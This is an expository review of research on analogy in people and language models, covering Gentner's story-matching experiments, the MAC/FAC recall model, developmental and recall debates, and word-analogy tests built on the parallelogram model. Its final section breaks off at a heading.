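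Across three studies, matching relations mattered most for whether people accepted a pair as analogous, even when no deep causal structure favoured them. People commonly accepted relations that overlapped in meaning without being synonyms, but they took longer to do so. The delay would fit with people re-representing the sentences before matching them, although they may simply hesitate over less obvious matches. Either way, they accept analogies between relations that SME would not match as first written. Encoding both buying and taking as OBTAIN makes an adjustment for the program that human readers appear to make themselves.

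## Writing stories that match only at chosen levels

A researcher who writes both stories in a pair can choose what they have in common. Gentner and colleagues did this for their 1993 study of how people remember and judge stories. They wrote 18 base stories, later 20, and several variants of each that keep some levels of the base and change others. Many earlier studies had used only one to four stories, which made it hard to know whether a finding would hold for other stories.

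### The hawk, the eagle and the two countries

The set about Karla the hawk has a base story and four variants:

| Version | Characters | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Hawk and hunter | The hunter shoots and misses. The hawk realises that he wants feathers and offers him some. He is grateful and promises not to shoot at hawks again. |
| Literal-similarity match | Eagle and sportsman | The same things happen for the same reasons. |
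| Analogy match | Small country and warlike neighbour | The same things happen for the same reasons, with missiles in place of arrows and computers in place of feathers. |
| Surface match | Eagle and sportsman | The eagle donates feathers to obtain a promise of peace. The sportsman attacks anyway and kills her with a bolt that carries her feathers. |
| First-order-only match | Small country and neighbour | The country sells a supercomputer to obtain a promise of peace. The neighbour attacks anyway and wins, using missiles that the country's own computers guide. |

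In every version, one side attacks the other, the victim hands over something valuable, and the attacker promises peace, but the reasons differ. In the base story, the failed attack leads the hawk to offer her feathers. In the surface and first-order-only versions, the victim hands over the gift before the attack and it helps the attack succeed.

Changing one level without changing the others is hard. The gift causes the promise in all five stories, so even the first-order-only version keeps part of the base's causal structure. The attack fails in the base but succeeds in the surface and first-order-only versions, so these two versions change an event as well as the causes.

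The first experiment used the analogy, surface and first-order-only variants. The second added two sets and a literal-similarity variant for every set. For the third, Gentner and colleagues wrote variants that share only objects with the base story. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist, had suggested that readers might supply missing causes themselves. Someone who reads that one country invades another may think of the usual reasons for war, so a surface match could share more with its base than the text states. An objects-only variant removes the events that would prompt such guesses.

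The printed example has a base story about three countries. Bolon and Salam are small and lie next to Mayonia, which is large and warlike. Bolon conquers Salam, then offers Mayonia control of it in return for its own independence. Mayonia overruns them both, because Bolon is too busy holding Salam down to resist. In the objects-only variant, two weak nations compete for tourists while a third has a thriving tourist trade. One of the weak nations tries to join the third in an advertising campaign, and a hurricane bankrupts all three.

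Gentner and colleagues say such pairs have "virtually no relational commonalities", but some do remain. The two weak nations still border each other, and one of them still seeks a deal with its stronger neighbour. Another set begins with Percy, a mockingbird who sings to a squirrel in the hope of getting seeds. In its objects-only variant, a magpie's song wakes a chipmunk, who asks for another song, so both stories have a small animal listening to a bird sing.

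### Controls on words and characters

Shared words can make two stories look alike regardless of their structure, so Gentner and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. For example, "hunter" becomes "sportsman", "arrows" becomes "bolts", and "pledged" becomes "promised". They allowed themselves to repeat only function words and a few connectives and prepositions that had no acceptable substitute.

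The stories don't always follow the rule. Gentner and colleagues printed more of the Bolon set in a 1991 report on the same research. The phrase "make the best of the situation" appears in the base story and in the analogy, surface and first-order-only versions. This repetition is harmless because it favours none of the variants.

A word that only one variant shares with the base is a bigger problem. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, reprint a set whose base story is about a teacher who wants a raise. The principal raises only his own salary, and the teacher sets fire to his office. In the analogy version, a ship's captain takes a holiday but denies his crew one, and a sailor blows up the captain's cabin. Both stories contain the word "revenge", which the first-order-only version lacks. This would give some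 help to a program that only counted shared words.

The characters' names differ between the base and its variants but stay the same or nearly the same across the variants, so Zerdia is an eagle in one story and a country in another. In some sets, Gentner and colleagues also changed the characters' sex in the analogy and first-order-only versions, turning a Mr Boyce into a Ms Boyce, to make them less like the base.

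The most important controls concern what the variants share with one another. The analogy and first-order-only versions have the same objects, so if readers treat them differently, the objects can't be the reason. The surface and first-order-only versions have the same causal structure, so a difference between them should come from the objects. Adding the literal-similarity version produces a two-by-two design: the objects either resemble those of the base or don't, and so do the causes, while the events should stay constant. (The diagram of this design in both the 1991 and the 1993 publication puts the surface and first-order-only matches in each other's places. The definitions in the text are the ones to follow.)

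The events can't stay exactly constant, because the choice of objects limits what can happen. A country can conquer another country, but the schoolboys in the analogy version of the Bolon story can only overpower and rob one another. The 1991 report acknowledges that first-order relations were therefore slightly more similar in pairs with similar objects. Comparing literal-similarity matches with analogy matches thus measures mostly the effect of objects, plus a small effect of events.

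In the memory test, participants read the base stories and a week later wrote down any that a new story brought to mind. All participants in an experiment read the same base stories, and each later saw only one variant from any set, so no kind of match had more memorable bases than another. Each base also ends with a detail that no variant repeats, such as Karla's hunter going off to shoot deer. A participant who mentions deer must remember the base, because they could not have worked out that detail from the variant.

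### Causal links must connect corresponding events

Two stories can contain the same number of CAUSE relations without being analogous. Gentner and colleagues show this with letters that stand for events:

1. A causes B, and B causes C.
2. x causes y, and y causes z.
3. x causes y, and z causes x.

Suppose that x corresponds to A, y to B and z to C. Pattern 2 then matches pattern 1 link for link. Pattern 3 also has two causal links, but it begins with z, whereas z's counterpart, C, comes last in pattern 1. Checking only whether each story contains two causes would not distinguish the three patterns. Under parallel connectivity, one CAUSE statement matches another only if their causes correspond and their effects correspond.

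The example depends on the events already having counterparts. Pattern 3 is also a chain, since z causes x and x causes y, so going by the letters alone, one could align it with pattern 1 by pairing z with A. Only the content of the events prevents this. If A and x are both refusals, for instance, A has to pair with x. The 1991 report uses a different third pattern, in which a and c each cause b, and no pairing of events can turn that into a chain.

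A writer can change the higher-order structure by reordering the events in a causal chain or by replacing the chain with a different arrangement of causes. Reordering keeps the number and arrangement of causes the same, so a solver can't succeed by noticing that only one story is a chain. But the solver then has to work out which events correspond before the causes are useful.

### Eight possible combinations

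Each of the three levels can match or fail to match, which gives eight combinations. The 1993 study has stories for five of them:

| Objects | First-order relations | Higher-order relations | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Match | Literal-similarity match |
| Differ | Match | Match | Analogy match |
| Match | Match | Differ | Surface match |
| Differ | Match | Differ | First-order-only match |
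| Match | Differ | Differ | Objects-only match |
| Differ | Differ | Differ | Unrelated stories, not a type of match in the study |
| Match | Differ | Match | No stories |
| Differ | Differ | Match | No stories |

In the last two rows, the higher-order structure would have to match without the events matching, which is impossible on a strict reading of the theory. For example, "a drought makes a farmer sell his cow" and "a joke makes a child laugh" both contain a CAUSE relation. But under parallel connectivity, the two CAUSE relations match only if the drought matches the joke and the sale matches the laugh.

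People see likenesses between stories whose events seem to have nothing in common. In one story, a king sends his son away to escape a prophecy and so brings it about. In another, a bank denies a rumour that it is failing, and the denial starts the run that ruins it. Sending a son away is not much like issuing a denial, but in both stories an attempt to prevent a disaster causes it. A defender of the strict reading can reply that both acts are attempts at prevention, so if the encoder describes them that way, the events match and the pair is an ordinary analogy match.

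Whether the last row is empty depends on how finely the encoder describes the events, and the 1993 stories already match some events only loosely. Percy sings to the squirrel, but in the analogy version a man named Sam gives his mother a gift from Tibet in the hope of a loan. These events correspond if both are described as offering something in hope of a return, but part of the story pair moves into the last row if they are described as singing and giving. A writer who wants to test higher-order structure on its own must therefore fix the level of description first, or two researchers could classify the same pair differently.

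### Different names for the same matches

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these pairs. Gentner's 1983 categories came before the stories, the experiments needed finer ones, and research on language models has added others:

| Kind of pair | 1983 article | 1993 study | Language-model research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal-similarity match | Literal similarity | Literal similarity (LS) | Near or close analogy |
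| Analogy match | Analogy | Analogy (AN) | True analogy, far analogy |
| Surface match | No separate name | Surface similarity (SS), mere appearance | No separate name in Inani and colleagues |
| First-order-only match | No separate name | FOR match | False analogy |
| Objects-only match | Mere appearance | Objects-only match (OO) | No separate name in Inani and colleagues |
| Unrelated stories | Anomaly | No separate name | No separate name in Inani and colleagues |

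"Mere appearance" is the label most likely to mislead, because its meaning changed between 1983 and 1993. The 1991 report also abbreviates surface matches inconsistently, using SM in most places and MA in a few. Abstraction, another of the 1983 categories, has no row because its base is a general principle rather than a story with characters.

In the last column, a story can be both "true" and "far" because the two labels describe different things. Inani and colleagues call a story a true analogy if it shares the source's causal structure, and a false one if it shares only the events. In their review of earlier work by Taylor Webb and colleagues, they call a comparison "far" if it is between different domains and "close" if it is within one. The true and false analogies about a sailor are therefore both far from the story of the teacher.

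### A worked item

The following item is an illustration and does not come from a published test. Its base story is a chain of three events: a refusal, a closure and a loss. The other versions use the same kinds of event.

| Version | Story |
|---|---|
| Base | A beekeeper refused to share her honey with a miller, so he closed the road to her hives, so she lost her harvest. |
| Surface match | A miller closed the road to a beekeeper's hives to mend it, so she lost her harvest, so she refused to share her honey with him. |
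| Analogy match | A drug firm declined to split its profits with a distributor, so the distributor shut down the firm's ordering website, so the firm forfeited a year's sales. |
| First-order-only match | A distributor shut down a drug firm's ordering website to repair it, so the firm forfeited a year's sales, so it declined to split its profits with the distributor. |

The surface match repeats the base story's wording so that the change in causes is easy to see. In a finished item, the surface match would need synonyms too.

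Encoding the stories requires a decision about the refusal. If the encoder writes it as REFUSE(beekeeper, SHARE(beekeeper, honey, miller)), it takes another relation as an argument and so counts as higher-order. Writing WITHHOLD(beekeeper, honey, miller) keeps it first-order. With that choice, the versions share these predicates with the base:

| Predicate in the base | Surface match | Analogy match | First-order-only match |
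|---|---|---|---|
| BEEKEEPER(x), MILLER(y), HONEY(z) | Yes | No | No |
| WITHHOLD(beekeeper, honey, miller) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CLOSE(miller, road) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LOSE(beekeeper, harvest) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAUSE[WITHHOLD, CLOSE] | No | Yes | No |
| CAUSE[CLOSE, LOSE] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The version in the last row still shares one of the base's two causal links, although it is meant to match only in first-order relations. Moving the refusal from the start of the chain to the end breaks the link between refusal and closure, but the closure still causes the loss. Pattern 3 in the 1993 example has the same weakness, since x still causes y there.

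Under the simplified scoring rule, each matched predicate earns 1 point and passes half its score to its arguments. Not counting objects, the analogy match scores 7 and the first-order-only match scores 5. Without the shared link, the first-order-only match would score 3, doubling the gap from 2 points to 4.

Rearranging the causes removes the shared link. The distributor shuts down the website to repair it, so the firm refuses to share its profits. In response, the distributor stops promoting the firm's drugs, and the firm loses a year's sales. The closure now causes the refusal, which causes the loss. Neither link occurs in the base story, but the new story needs an extra event to make the loss believable.

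### Keeping the order of telling fixed

Another flaw in the worked item is that a solver could pick the analogy match by comparing the order of events, without considering what caused what. The base and the analogy match both mention the refusal, then the closure, then the loss, while the first-order-only match begins with the closure and ends with the refusal.

The 1993 stories have this flaw too. Publications by Gentner's team and by Inani and colleagues print a base, an analogy match and a first-order-only match for four of the sets, and the pattern is the same in all four:

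- **Karla:** the attack comes before the gift in the base and the analogy match, but after it in the first-order-only match.
- **Bolon:** the conquest comes before the offer to the stronger neighbour in the base. In the first-order-only match, one schoolboy offers to help a bully rob another before he chases the victim.
- **Percy:** the squirrel objects only after hearing the song, and in the analogy match Sam's mother objects after seeing the gift. In the first-order-only match, she scolds him for wasting his time before he gives it to her.
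- **The teacher:** the principal's announcement comes before the fire. In the first-order-only match, the sailor attacks the captain's cabin before the captain announces his holiday.

The controls that Gentner and colleagues describe don't include the order in which a story tells its events. This order doesn't affect their computer simulation, SME, because the statements it receives have no order of telling, but human readers and language models may detect it. When Inani and colleagues had a GPT model write hints for the teacher item, the hints mentioned that events in the false analogy felt "out of order".

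Stories tend to change order in this way because writers usually put causes before effects. The word "because" lets them put the effect first. The two drug-firm stories can then present the refusal, the closure and the loss in the same order:

| Sentence | Analogy match | First-order-only match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drug firm declined to split its profits with a distributor because it wanted to keep them. | A drug firm declined to split its profits with a distributor because it had forfeited a year's sales. |
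| 2 | The distributor shut down the firm's ordering website because the firm had declined. | The distributor shut down the firm's ordering website because the site needed repairs. |
| 3 | The firm forfeited a year's sales because the site was down. | The firm forfeited a year's sales because the site was down. |

The two stories now have identical main clauses and differ only in the reasons they give. Both have three "because" clauses, while the base uses "so", which means neither story's connectives are closer to the base's. Each also gives one event a reason from outside the chain (a wish to keep the profits in one, repairs in the other). Their third sentence is the same because it states the causal link they share with the base.

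This fixes the order in which the reader learns of the events, but not the order in which they happen. A solver that reconstructs the timeline could still detect that the refusal happens first in one story and last in the other. To fix the timeline as well, a writer can keep the events in their original order and give each one an outside cause. For example, the firm refuses, then the site goes down for repairs, then the firm loses its sales because of a product recall. But the three events then have no causal links to each other, so a solver could reject the story merely for being disconnected.

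A set of items can also vary the order of telling independently of the causes. In half the items, the analogy match would follow the base's order and the first-order-only match would not. In the other half, the analogy match would begin with the loss and the first-order-only match would follow the base's order. A solver that chooses by the order of telling would then get half the items wrong.

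## How people judge and recall each kind of match

When people judge whether two stories are analogous, the causes in the stories matter most. When one story has to bring another to mind, the characters and objects matter more. Gentner and colleagues found this in their 1993 study by using the same sets of stories in four tasks:

- **Soundness:** readers saw two stories and rated from 1 to 5 how well they could infer the second from the first. The revised instructions told them to imagine that they had read only the beginning of the second story and had to predict the rest.
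- **Similarity:** readers rated from 1 to 5 how much the two stories resembled each other overall. Gentner and colleagues kept this instruction vague to get people's own sense of what makes stories similar.
- **Recall:** participants read 32 stories. About a week later they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that each brought to mind.
- **Recognition:** participants read the 32 stories and a week later saw pairs of variants. They chose the one in each pair that better matched a story they had read.

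Raters had both stories in front of them. In the recall and recognition tasks, the base story existed only in memory.

### Sound matches and memorable matches

In Experiment 1, thirty MIT students read 18 base stories mixed with 14 unrelated ones. A week later, each read six analogy matches, six surface matches and six first-order-only matches. Two judges scored what the students wrote, without knowing which kind of match had prompted it. They counted a story as recalled if the student's version contained at least some of its important elements. The students then rated the soundness of the same pairs of stories.

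The table gives the results of the first three experiments. Soundness and similarity are mean ratings out of 5, and recall is the proportion of base stories that participants recalled.

| Measure | Literal-similarity match | Analogy match | Surface match | First-order-only match | Objects-only match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, soundness | – | 4.40 | 2.80 | 2.74 | – |
| Experiment 1, recall | – | .44 | .78 | .25 | – |
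| Experiment 2, soundness | 4.41 | 4.16 | 2.70 | 2.58 | – |
| Experiment 2, similarity | 4.50 | 4.09 | 3.40 | 2.88 | – |
| Experiment 2, recall | .56 | .12 | .53 | .09 | – |
| Experiment 3, soundness | 4.16 | 3.85 | 2.38 | – | 1.76 |
| Experiment 3, similarity | 4.59 | 4.01 | 3.21 | – | 2.30 |
| Experiment 3, recall | .62 | .07 | .52 | – | .17 |

In Experiment 1, surface matches reminded students of far more stories than analogy matches did, but the students rated the analogy matches as much sounder and considered most of the stories they recalled poor matches.

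The recall result is weaker on the strictest measure, which counts only the unique final detail of each base story, such as the deer in Karla's. On this measure, surface matches scored .26, analogy matches .21 and first-order-only matches .13, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

The soundness result could have come from the instructions, which described a poor match as "superficial" and so might have led students to disregard the characters. For Experiment 2, Gentner and colleagues removed this wording and gave the new instructions to 20 raters at Hampshire College, while another 20 at the University of Illinois received the old wording. Both groups preferred the literal-similarity and analogy matches by a wide margin. The old wording didn't lower the ratings of surface matches, which averaged 3.10 with it and 2.70 without it, though the two groups came from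 different colleges.

Experiment 2, in which 36 Illinois students did the recall task, also tested three views of memory. Researchers in case-based reasoning, an approach to AI that solves new problems by adapting stored ones, held that people index their memories by goals and causes. If so, literal-similarity and analogy matches should prompt the most recall. In many mathematical models of memory, a single kind of overall similarity governs retrieval, so recall should follow the similarity ratings. Gentner and colleagues predicted that shared objects would matter most.

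Because Experiment 2 crossed objects with causes, subtracting one mean from another shows how much each contributes:

| Change to the pair | Soundness | Similarity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add shared objects when the causes match | +0.25 | +0.41 | +.44 |
| Add shared objects when the causes differ | +0.12 | +0.52 | +.44 |
| Add shared causes when the objects match | +1.71 | +1.10 | +.03 |
| Add shared causes when the objects differ | +1.58 | +1.21 | +.03 |

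Recall depended heavily on shared objects and hardly at all on shared causes. Soundness ratings showed the reverse pattern, and similarity ratings depended on both. Across the 80 story pairs, similarity correlated with soundness at .69, but neither rating correlated significantly with recall (.17 for similarity and .008 for soundness). This counts against both rival views.

Two of the smaller effects are less certain. Shared objects did not have a statistically significant effect on soundness ratings, but 20 raters could have been too few to detect a small one. The effect of shared causes on recall varied. In Experiment 1, analogy matches prompted significantly more recall than first-order-only matches (.44 against .25). Gentner and colleagues concluded that higher-order relations can sometimes help people retrieve a story, but less reliably than objects do.

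People don't always judge by structure, even with both items in view. In 1987, Stephen Reed asked people how useful one mathematics problem would be for solving another, and they relied heavily on surface features. They sometimes rated a problem with a similar story but a different solution above one with the same solution. Gentner and colleagues suggest that these people lacked the mathematics to recognise or use the better match. The Karla stories require no such expertise, so they may show people's judgement at its best.

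### Whether readers supplied the causes or forgot them

Experiment 3 tested Hammond's suggestion that surface matches prompt recall because readers fill in the missing causes themselves. In the recall task, 32 Illinois students each read seven analogy matches, six literal-similarity matches and seven others. The others were surface matches for half the students and objects-only matches for the rest. Objects-only matches lack the events that would suggest a cause, so on Hammond's account they should have prompted less recall than analogies, but recall was higher for objects-only matches (.17) than for analogies (.07).

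Inferred causes therefore can't be the whole explanation. But surface matches, at .52, prompted three times as much recall as objects-only matches. Shared events evidently help recall a great deal when the objects are also similar, but the experiment can't separate their direct effect from the effect of any causes readers infer from them.

Experiment 4 tested whether readers had never absorbed the causal structure of the base stories, or had forgotten it within a week. Hammond and two colleagues had raised this possibility after finding that scrambled cue stories produced the same pattern of recall as intact ones. Gentner and colleagues gave 27 Northwestern students the usual reading task and tested their recognition a week later. Fourteen of the students chose between literal-similarity and surface matches, and picked the literal-similarity match 82 percent of the time. The characters in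 both kinds of match resemble those in the base story, so the students must have remembered something about the plot.

The other 13 students chose between analogy and first-order-only matches, and they picked the analogy 55 percent of the time, which was no better than chance. They had read the same base stories under the same conditions, so they presumably remembered as much, but a story about two countries didn't help them retrieve the one about the hawk. Gentner and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lies in retrieval rather than storage.

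The 82 percent result is less conclusive evidence that people stored the causes. In the Karla set, the attack fails in the base story and succeeds in the surface match, so a student who remembered only that the hawk survived could have chosen correctly. The result does rule out the simplest version of the objection, that people remembered only the characters.

### A two-stage model of recall

People care about structure when they compare stories, yet they often recall matches that lack it. In *MAC/FAC*, Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) explain this with a model that searches memory in two stages. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". A full structural comparison with everything a person remembers would take too long, so the model first makes a quick comparison and then examines only the best candidates closely.

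For the cheap comparison, the model summarises each story as a list of counts, called a content vector. The list records how often each predicate occurs and leaves out what the predicates apply to. If $c(p)$ is the list for the new story and $c(m)$ the list for a story in memory, their score is

$$\text{score}(p, m) = \frac{c(p) \cdot c(m)}{\lVert c(p) \rVert \, \lVert c(m) \rVert}.$$

The model multiplies the two counts for each predicate and adds the results to get the top of the fraction. The bottom adjusts for the length of the lists, so that a long story doesn't score higher merely by containing more. For the example encodings of the solar system and the atom in *MAC/FAC*, the top is 14 and the bottom is $\sqrt{24 \times 17}$, or about 20.2, which gives a score of 0.69. The model keeps the story with the highest score and any others within 10 percent of it.

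This comparison can't detect what causes what. Suppose that memory contains two stories:

- **Story 1:** CAUSE[REFUSE(x, y), ATTACK(y, x)]. A refusal causes an attack.
- **Story 2:** CAUSE[ATTACK(y, x), REFUSE(x, y)]. An attack causes a refusal.

Both stories contain one CAUSE, one REFUSE and one ATTACK, so their lists are identical. Any new story, such as one in which a refusal causes an attack, will score the same against both.

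The second stage can tell them apart because it runs SME on the surviving candidates. With story 1, the CAUSE statements and their arguments match. With story 2, only the separate REFUSE and ATTACK statements match, because matching the CAUSE statements would pair the refusal with the attack. Under the simplified scoring rule, story 1 gets 4 points and story 2 gets 2. The model again keeps only candidates within 10 percent of the best, so it drops story 2.

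SME runs in literal-similarity mode at this stage because analogy mode would reject most of the surface matches that people do recall. SME tends to score an analogy match above a surface match when it receives both. But the first stage often fails to pass on the analogy match, so SME can't select it.

Forbus and his co-authors tested the model on the nine sets of stories the team had already encoded. They put all four variants from each set in memory and presented each base story in turn. On average, 3.4 stories passed the first stage and 1.6 passed the second. The model retrieved the literal-similarity match for 78 percent of the base stories, the surface match for 44 percent, the analogy match for 22 percent and the first-order-only match for none.

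The model ranks the kinds of match in the same order as people do, but the proportions differ. People recalled almost as much from surface matches as from literal-similarity matches. The model's preference for surface matches depends partly on how the stories are encoded. The published encoding of Karla's story lists 26 attributes, five of them for the deer in the last sentence, and listing fewer would give objects less influence on the counts.

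Evidence on the speed of recognition also favours two stages. In an experiment by Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon, people could quickly reject a sentence of new words, such as "Andrew accosted Mary". After seeing "Helen attracted Jeff", they needed about 700 milliseconds before they could reject "Jeff attracted Helen", which has the same words in different roles.

### Causes also determine what people infer

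Soundness ratings show that people value shared causes, but the 1993 variants also differed in some of their events. Clement and Gentner controlled for this by keeping the matching fact constant and changing only its cause. One of their passages describes the Tams, creatures that grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. An analogous passage describes robots that gather data from planets with probes. Two facts about the robots match facts about the Tams, but in each version of the robot passage only one of them also has a matching cause:

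| Fact | Cause for the Tams | Cause for the robots, version 1 | Cause for the robots, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They sometimes stop using the underbelly or probe. | The minerals in one spot run out. | The data in one place run out. | Their computers overheat. |
| The underbelly or probe can't work on a new rock or planet. | It has adapted to one rock. | It is too delicate to survive the flight. | It has adapted to one planet. |

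In one experiment, 24 students read four such pairs of passages and rated how well each fact supported the analogy on a scale from 1 to 7. Facts with a matching cause averaged 6.28 and the others 4.89. Another 24 students read only the passages about the target, such as the robots, and rated how important each fact was. They rated the two kinds of fact almost the same, 5.22 and 5.31, so the difference came from the comparison with the base.

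When the first group had to choose the fact that best supported the analogy, they picked the one with a matching cause 76 times out of 96, and they mentioned that cause when explaining 56 of those choices. Some who picked the other fact had imagined a matching cause that the passage left out or even contradicted. So readers do sometimes supply causes, as Hammond had supposed.

In the second experiment, 16 students read the target passage without either fact and used the analogy to predict something new about the target. Fifty-three percent of their predictions were the fact that followed from the shared cause, and 12 percent were the other fact. Among 16 students who hadn't read the base passage, each fact made up 12 percent of predictions. Shared causes therefore affect which new conclusions people draw from an analogy, as well as how highly they rate it.

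### From objects to relations in childhood

Young children rely more on object similarity than adults do. In Gentner and Toupin's *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy* (1986), children acted out a story with toys, then again with new characters. Both younger and older children made more mistakes when the new characters looked unlike the ones they replaced. Only the older group, aged eight to ten, did better when the story made its causal structure explicit.

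Gentner reports in her 2025 survey that even infants can abstract a common relation from several examples. But young children often attend to a striking object instead of the pattern it belongs to. They may not yet know enough about the relevant relations, or they may not yet be able to ignore an object match. The first explanation predicts that children will shift to relations at different ages in different subjects, as they learn about each. The second predicts a more general change as the brain matures.

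Age also affects how much help children need. In a study of children and apes, participants could find a hidden reward by matching the relative positions of containers in two arrays. Three-year-olds succeeded only if something physical, such as a tube, connected the corresponding containers, while a visual link was enough for four-year-olds.

### The dispute over surface-driven recall

Researchers agree that people often fail to retrieve an analogy they know. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the 1980s, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10 percent of people normally find it. About 30 percent found it after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75 percent did when also given a hint that the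 story might be relevant.

Researchers disagree about whether memory favours surface features in general or only appeared to because of how the experiments were designed. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, gave people several stories, then a cue that matched one story only in structure and another only in surface features. People recalled the structural match more often. The result held in two further experiments, one with more surface matches among the stories and one with extra stories and an intervening task, which brought the procedure closer to the older studies.

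Critics of the older experiments say that participants had little reason to think hard about a long series of inconsequential stories, and that the surface matches may have accidentally shared some structure with the base stories. The second criticism has some merit, because the surface matches in the Karla sets keep some of the base story's causal links. But the first-order-only matches were meant to have the same causal structure as the surface matches, and people recalled far less from them. The shared causal links are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in recall.

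Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, addressed both criticisms and concluded that the surface advantage is real. *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem* reached the same conclusion with a procedure that made the two kinds of match equally available and distinguished recalled analogies from invented ones. The study with *Jurassic Park* and other popular films also supports this conclusion.

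Lucas Raynal and Emmanuel Sander have since proposed a compromise called ADAPTER, based on about a hundred studies from the past fifty years. According to Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*, the model holds that people recall by structure when they have a familiar category for the situation, such as an excuse or a superstition, and by surface when they don't. A friend who turns down a dinner invitation because of another appointment might remind someone of the time they blamed a sore knee for missing sports training. The settings differ, but both events involve an excuse.

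MAC/FAC can accommodate this. If a person encodes both events with the predicate EXCUSE, the word appears in both lists of counts, and even the first stage, which takes little computation, can use it. In 1993, Gentner and colleagues explained experts' better recall in much the same way, saying that experts describe many situations in their field with the same concepts. They also noted that people retrieved structurally similar proverbs more often after writing out what each proverb meant than after just reading it. Researchers still disagree about how often people encode everyday situations this way without prompting. The compromise also needs an independent way to establish which categories a participant has available, or it could explain almost any result after the fact.

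### Judgement and recall in a test of a machine

Both sides of this dispute accept that people can find common structure when they compare two situations directly. A test that shows a language model a base story and two candidates together requires this kind of comparison, so it measures judgement, not recall. If the model picks the analogy match, that does not show it would have recalled the base story without seeing it. If it picks the surface match, the surface bias in human recall does not justify the choice, because people who can see both stories rate the analogy higher.

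The wording of the question matters too. In Experiment 2, analogy matches scored 1.46 points higher than surface matches on soundness but only 0.69 points higher on similarity. Asking a model which candidate is "more similar" therefore gives it some reason to consider shared characters, while asking which candidate's events it could better predict from the base story emphasizes causes. To test recall, a researcher would have to present many stories first, then the cue story on its own, and see which earlier story the model brings up.

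## Word and symbol analogies as tests of first-order relations

Many analogy tests for language models use pairs of words, such as "horse is to stable as chicken is to coop", or short strings of letters and digits instead of stories. These items are quick to write and easy to score, but they have far less structure than the Karla stories. Most test whether a solver can find one first-order relation and apply it to new objects.

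### Three ways to answer a four-term analogy

A four-term analogy has the form A:B::C:?, which means "A is to B as C is to what?" *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example horse:stable::chicken:?. The first pair suggests the relation BELONGS-IN(horse, stable). The answer must make BELONGS-IN(chicken, ?) true, and "coop" does. Young children often answer "egg" because they associate chickens with eggs.

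A test writer can include wrong answers that appeal for different reasons. Adding "garage" to this item gives one of each kind:

| Answer | Relation to the chicken | Attributes shared with the stable |
|---|---|---|
| Coop (relational answer) | The chicken belongs in it. | Walls, roof, door |
| Egg (association lure) | The chicken lays it. | None |
| Garage (attribute lure) | None | Walls, roof, door |

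LAYS(chicken, egg) is also a first-order relation, so an association lure tests whether the solver has found the *same* relation as in the first pair, not just any relation.

The item is flawed because a coop also resembles a stable. A solver could pick "coop" as the only option that both looks like a stable and goes with chickens. "Horse is to stable as arrow is to ..." avoids this problem. "Bow" is the association lure, "barn" is the attribute lure, and the relational answer, "quiver", looks nothing like a stable.

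Some word pairs, such as joke:laughter, name a cause and its effect. An encoder could write this as a CAUSE relation between two events, which would make the relation higher-order. But the item has only one causal link, so the solver doesn't have to work out how several causes are connected.

### The parallelogram model

In 1973, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the model that completes an analogy with parallel arrows between concepts in a space. The step from A to B should equal the step from C to D:

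$$B - A = D - C, \quad \text{so} \quad D = C + B - A.$$

The four points then form a parallelogram. If man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2) and king at (4, 1), the model predicts that queen should be at (4, 2). Computer scientists later found that this works for some word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from which words appear near each other in large collections of text.

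The equation can't hold exactly for every relation. "Flower is to tulip as bird is to ..." has many good answers, including robin and eagle, but the equation gives only one point, so robin and eagle would both have to be there. Opposites cause a similar problem. "Happy is to sad as sad is to happy" uses the same relation twice, but the step from happy to sad runs in the opposite direction to the step from sad to happy, so the two can be equal only if both words are at the same point.

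Gentner and Clement pointed out that causes are also hard to represent in the model. An arrow between two points can't take another arrow as its argument, so the model has no equivalent of a higher-order relation.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, review several problems with the parallelogram model, even where it appears to succeed. The point it predicts is often closest to one of the three words in the question, and programs then find the expected answer only because they exclude those words. In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared the model with thousands of human answers and found that similarity to C, the third word in the question, predicted the full range of answers better.

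### Ratings of human and model answers

Liu and colleagues suspected that the parallelogram might describe good analogies even if people often fail to produce them. They gave the 846 problems from the 2020 study to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered every problem ten times in each of four wordings. For a subset of the problems, 390 US adults then rated how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B, from 1 to 7.

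On average, answers from five of the six models scored slightly higher than people's. The difference was 0.18 points for GPT-5-mini and between 0.08 and 0.17 for the other four. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, was level with people.

The models' advantage came mostly from people's weaker answers. People gave many unusual answers, and the most common answer to a problem made up only 64 percent of their responses, compared with 85 percent of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model scored significantly higher than people, and two scored slightly lower. The settings for the four open-weight models also excluded their least likely words, which may have removed some poor answers, while people's answers had no such filter.

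Still, the models found some good answers that nobody in the human sample gave. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ...", raters scored the models' answer "shock" at 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", at 5.62.

The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. When their answers were closer to C, the advantage was, if anything, smaller. After Liu and colleagues used more than 120,000 other analogies to make the embeddings fit parallelograms better, the correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings rose from .16 to .24. This supports the parallelogram as a partial account of what people consider a good analogy, but a correlation of .24 explains only about 6 percent of the variation in ratings.

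### How much association explains

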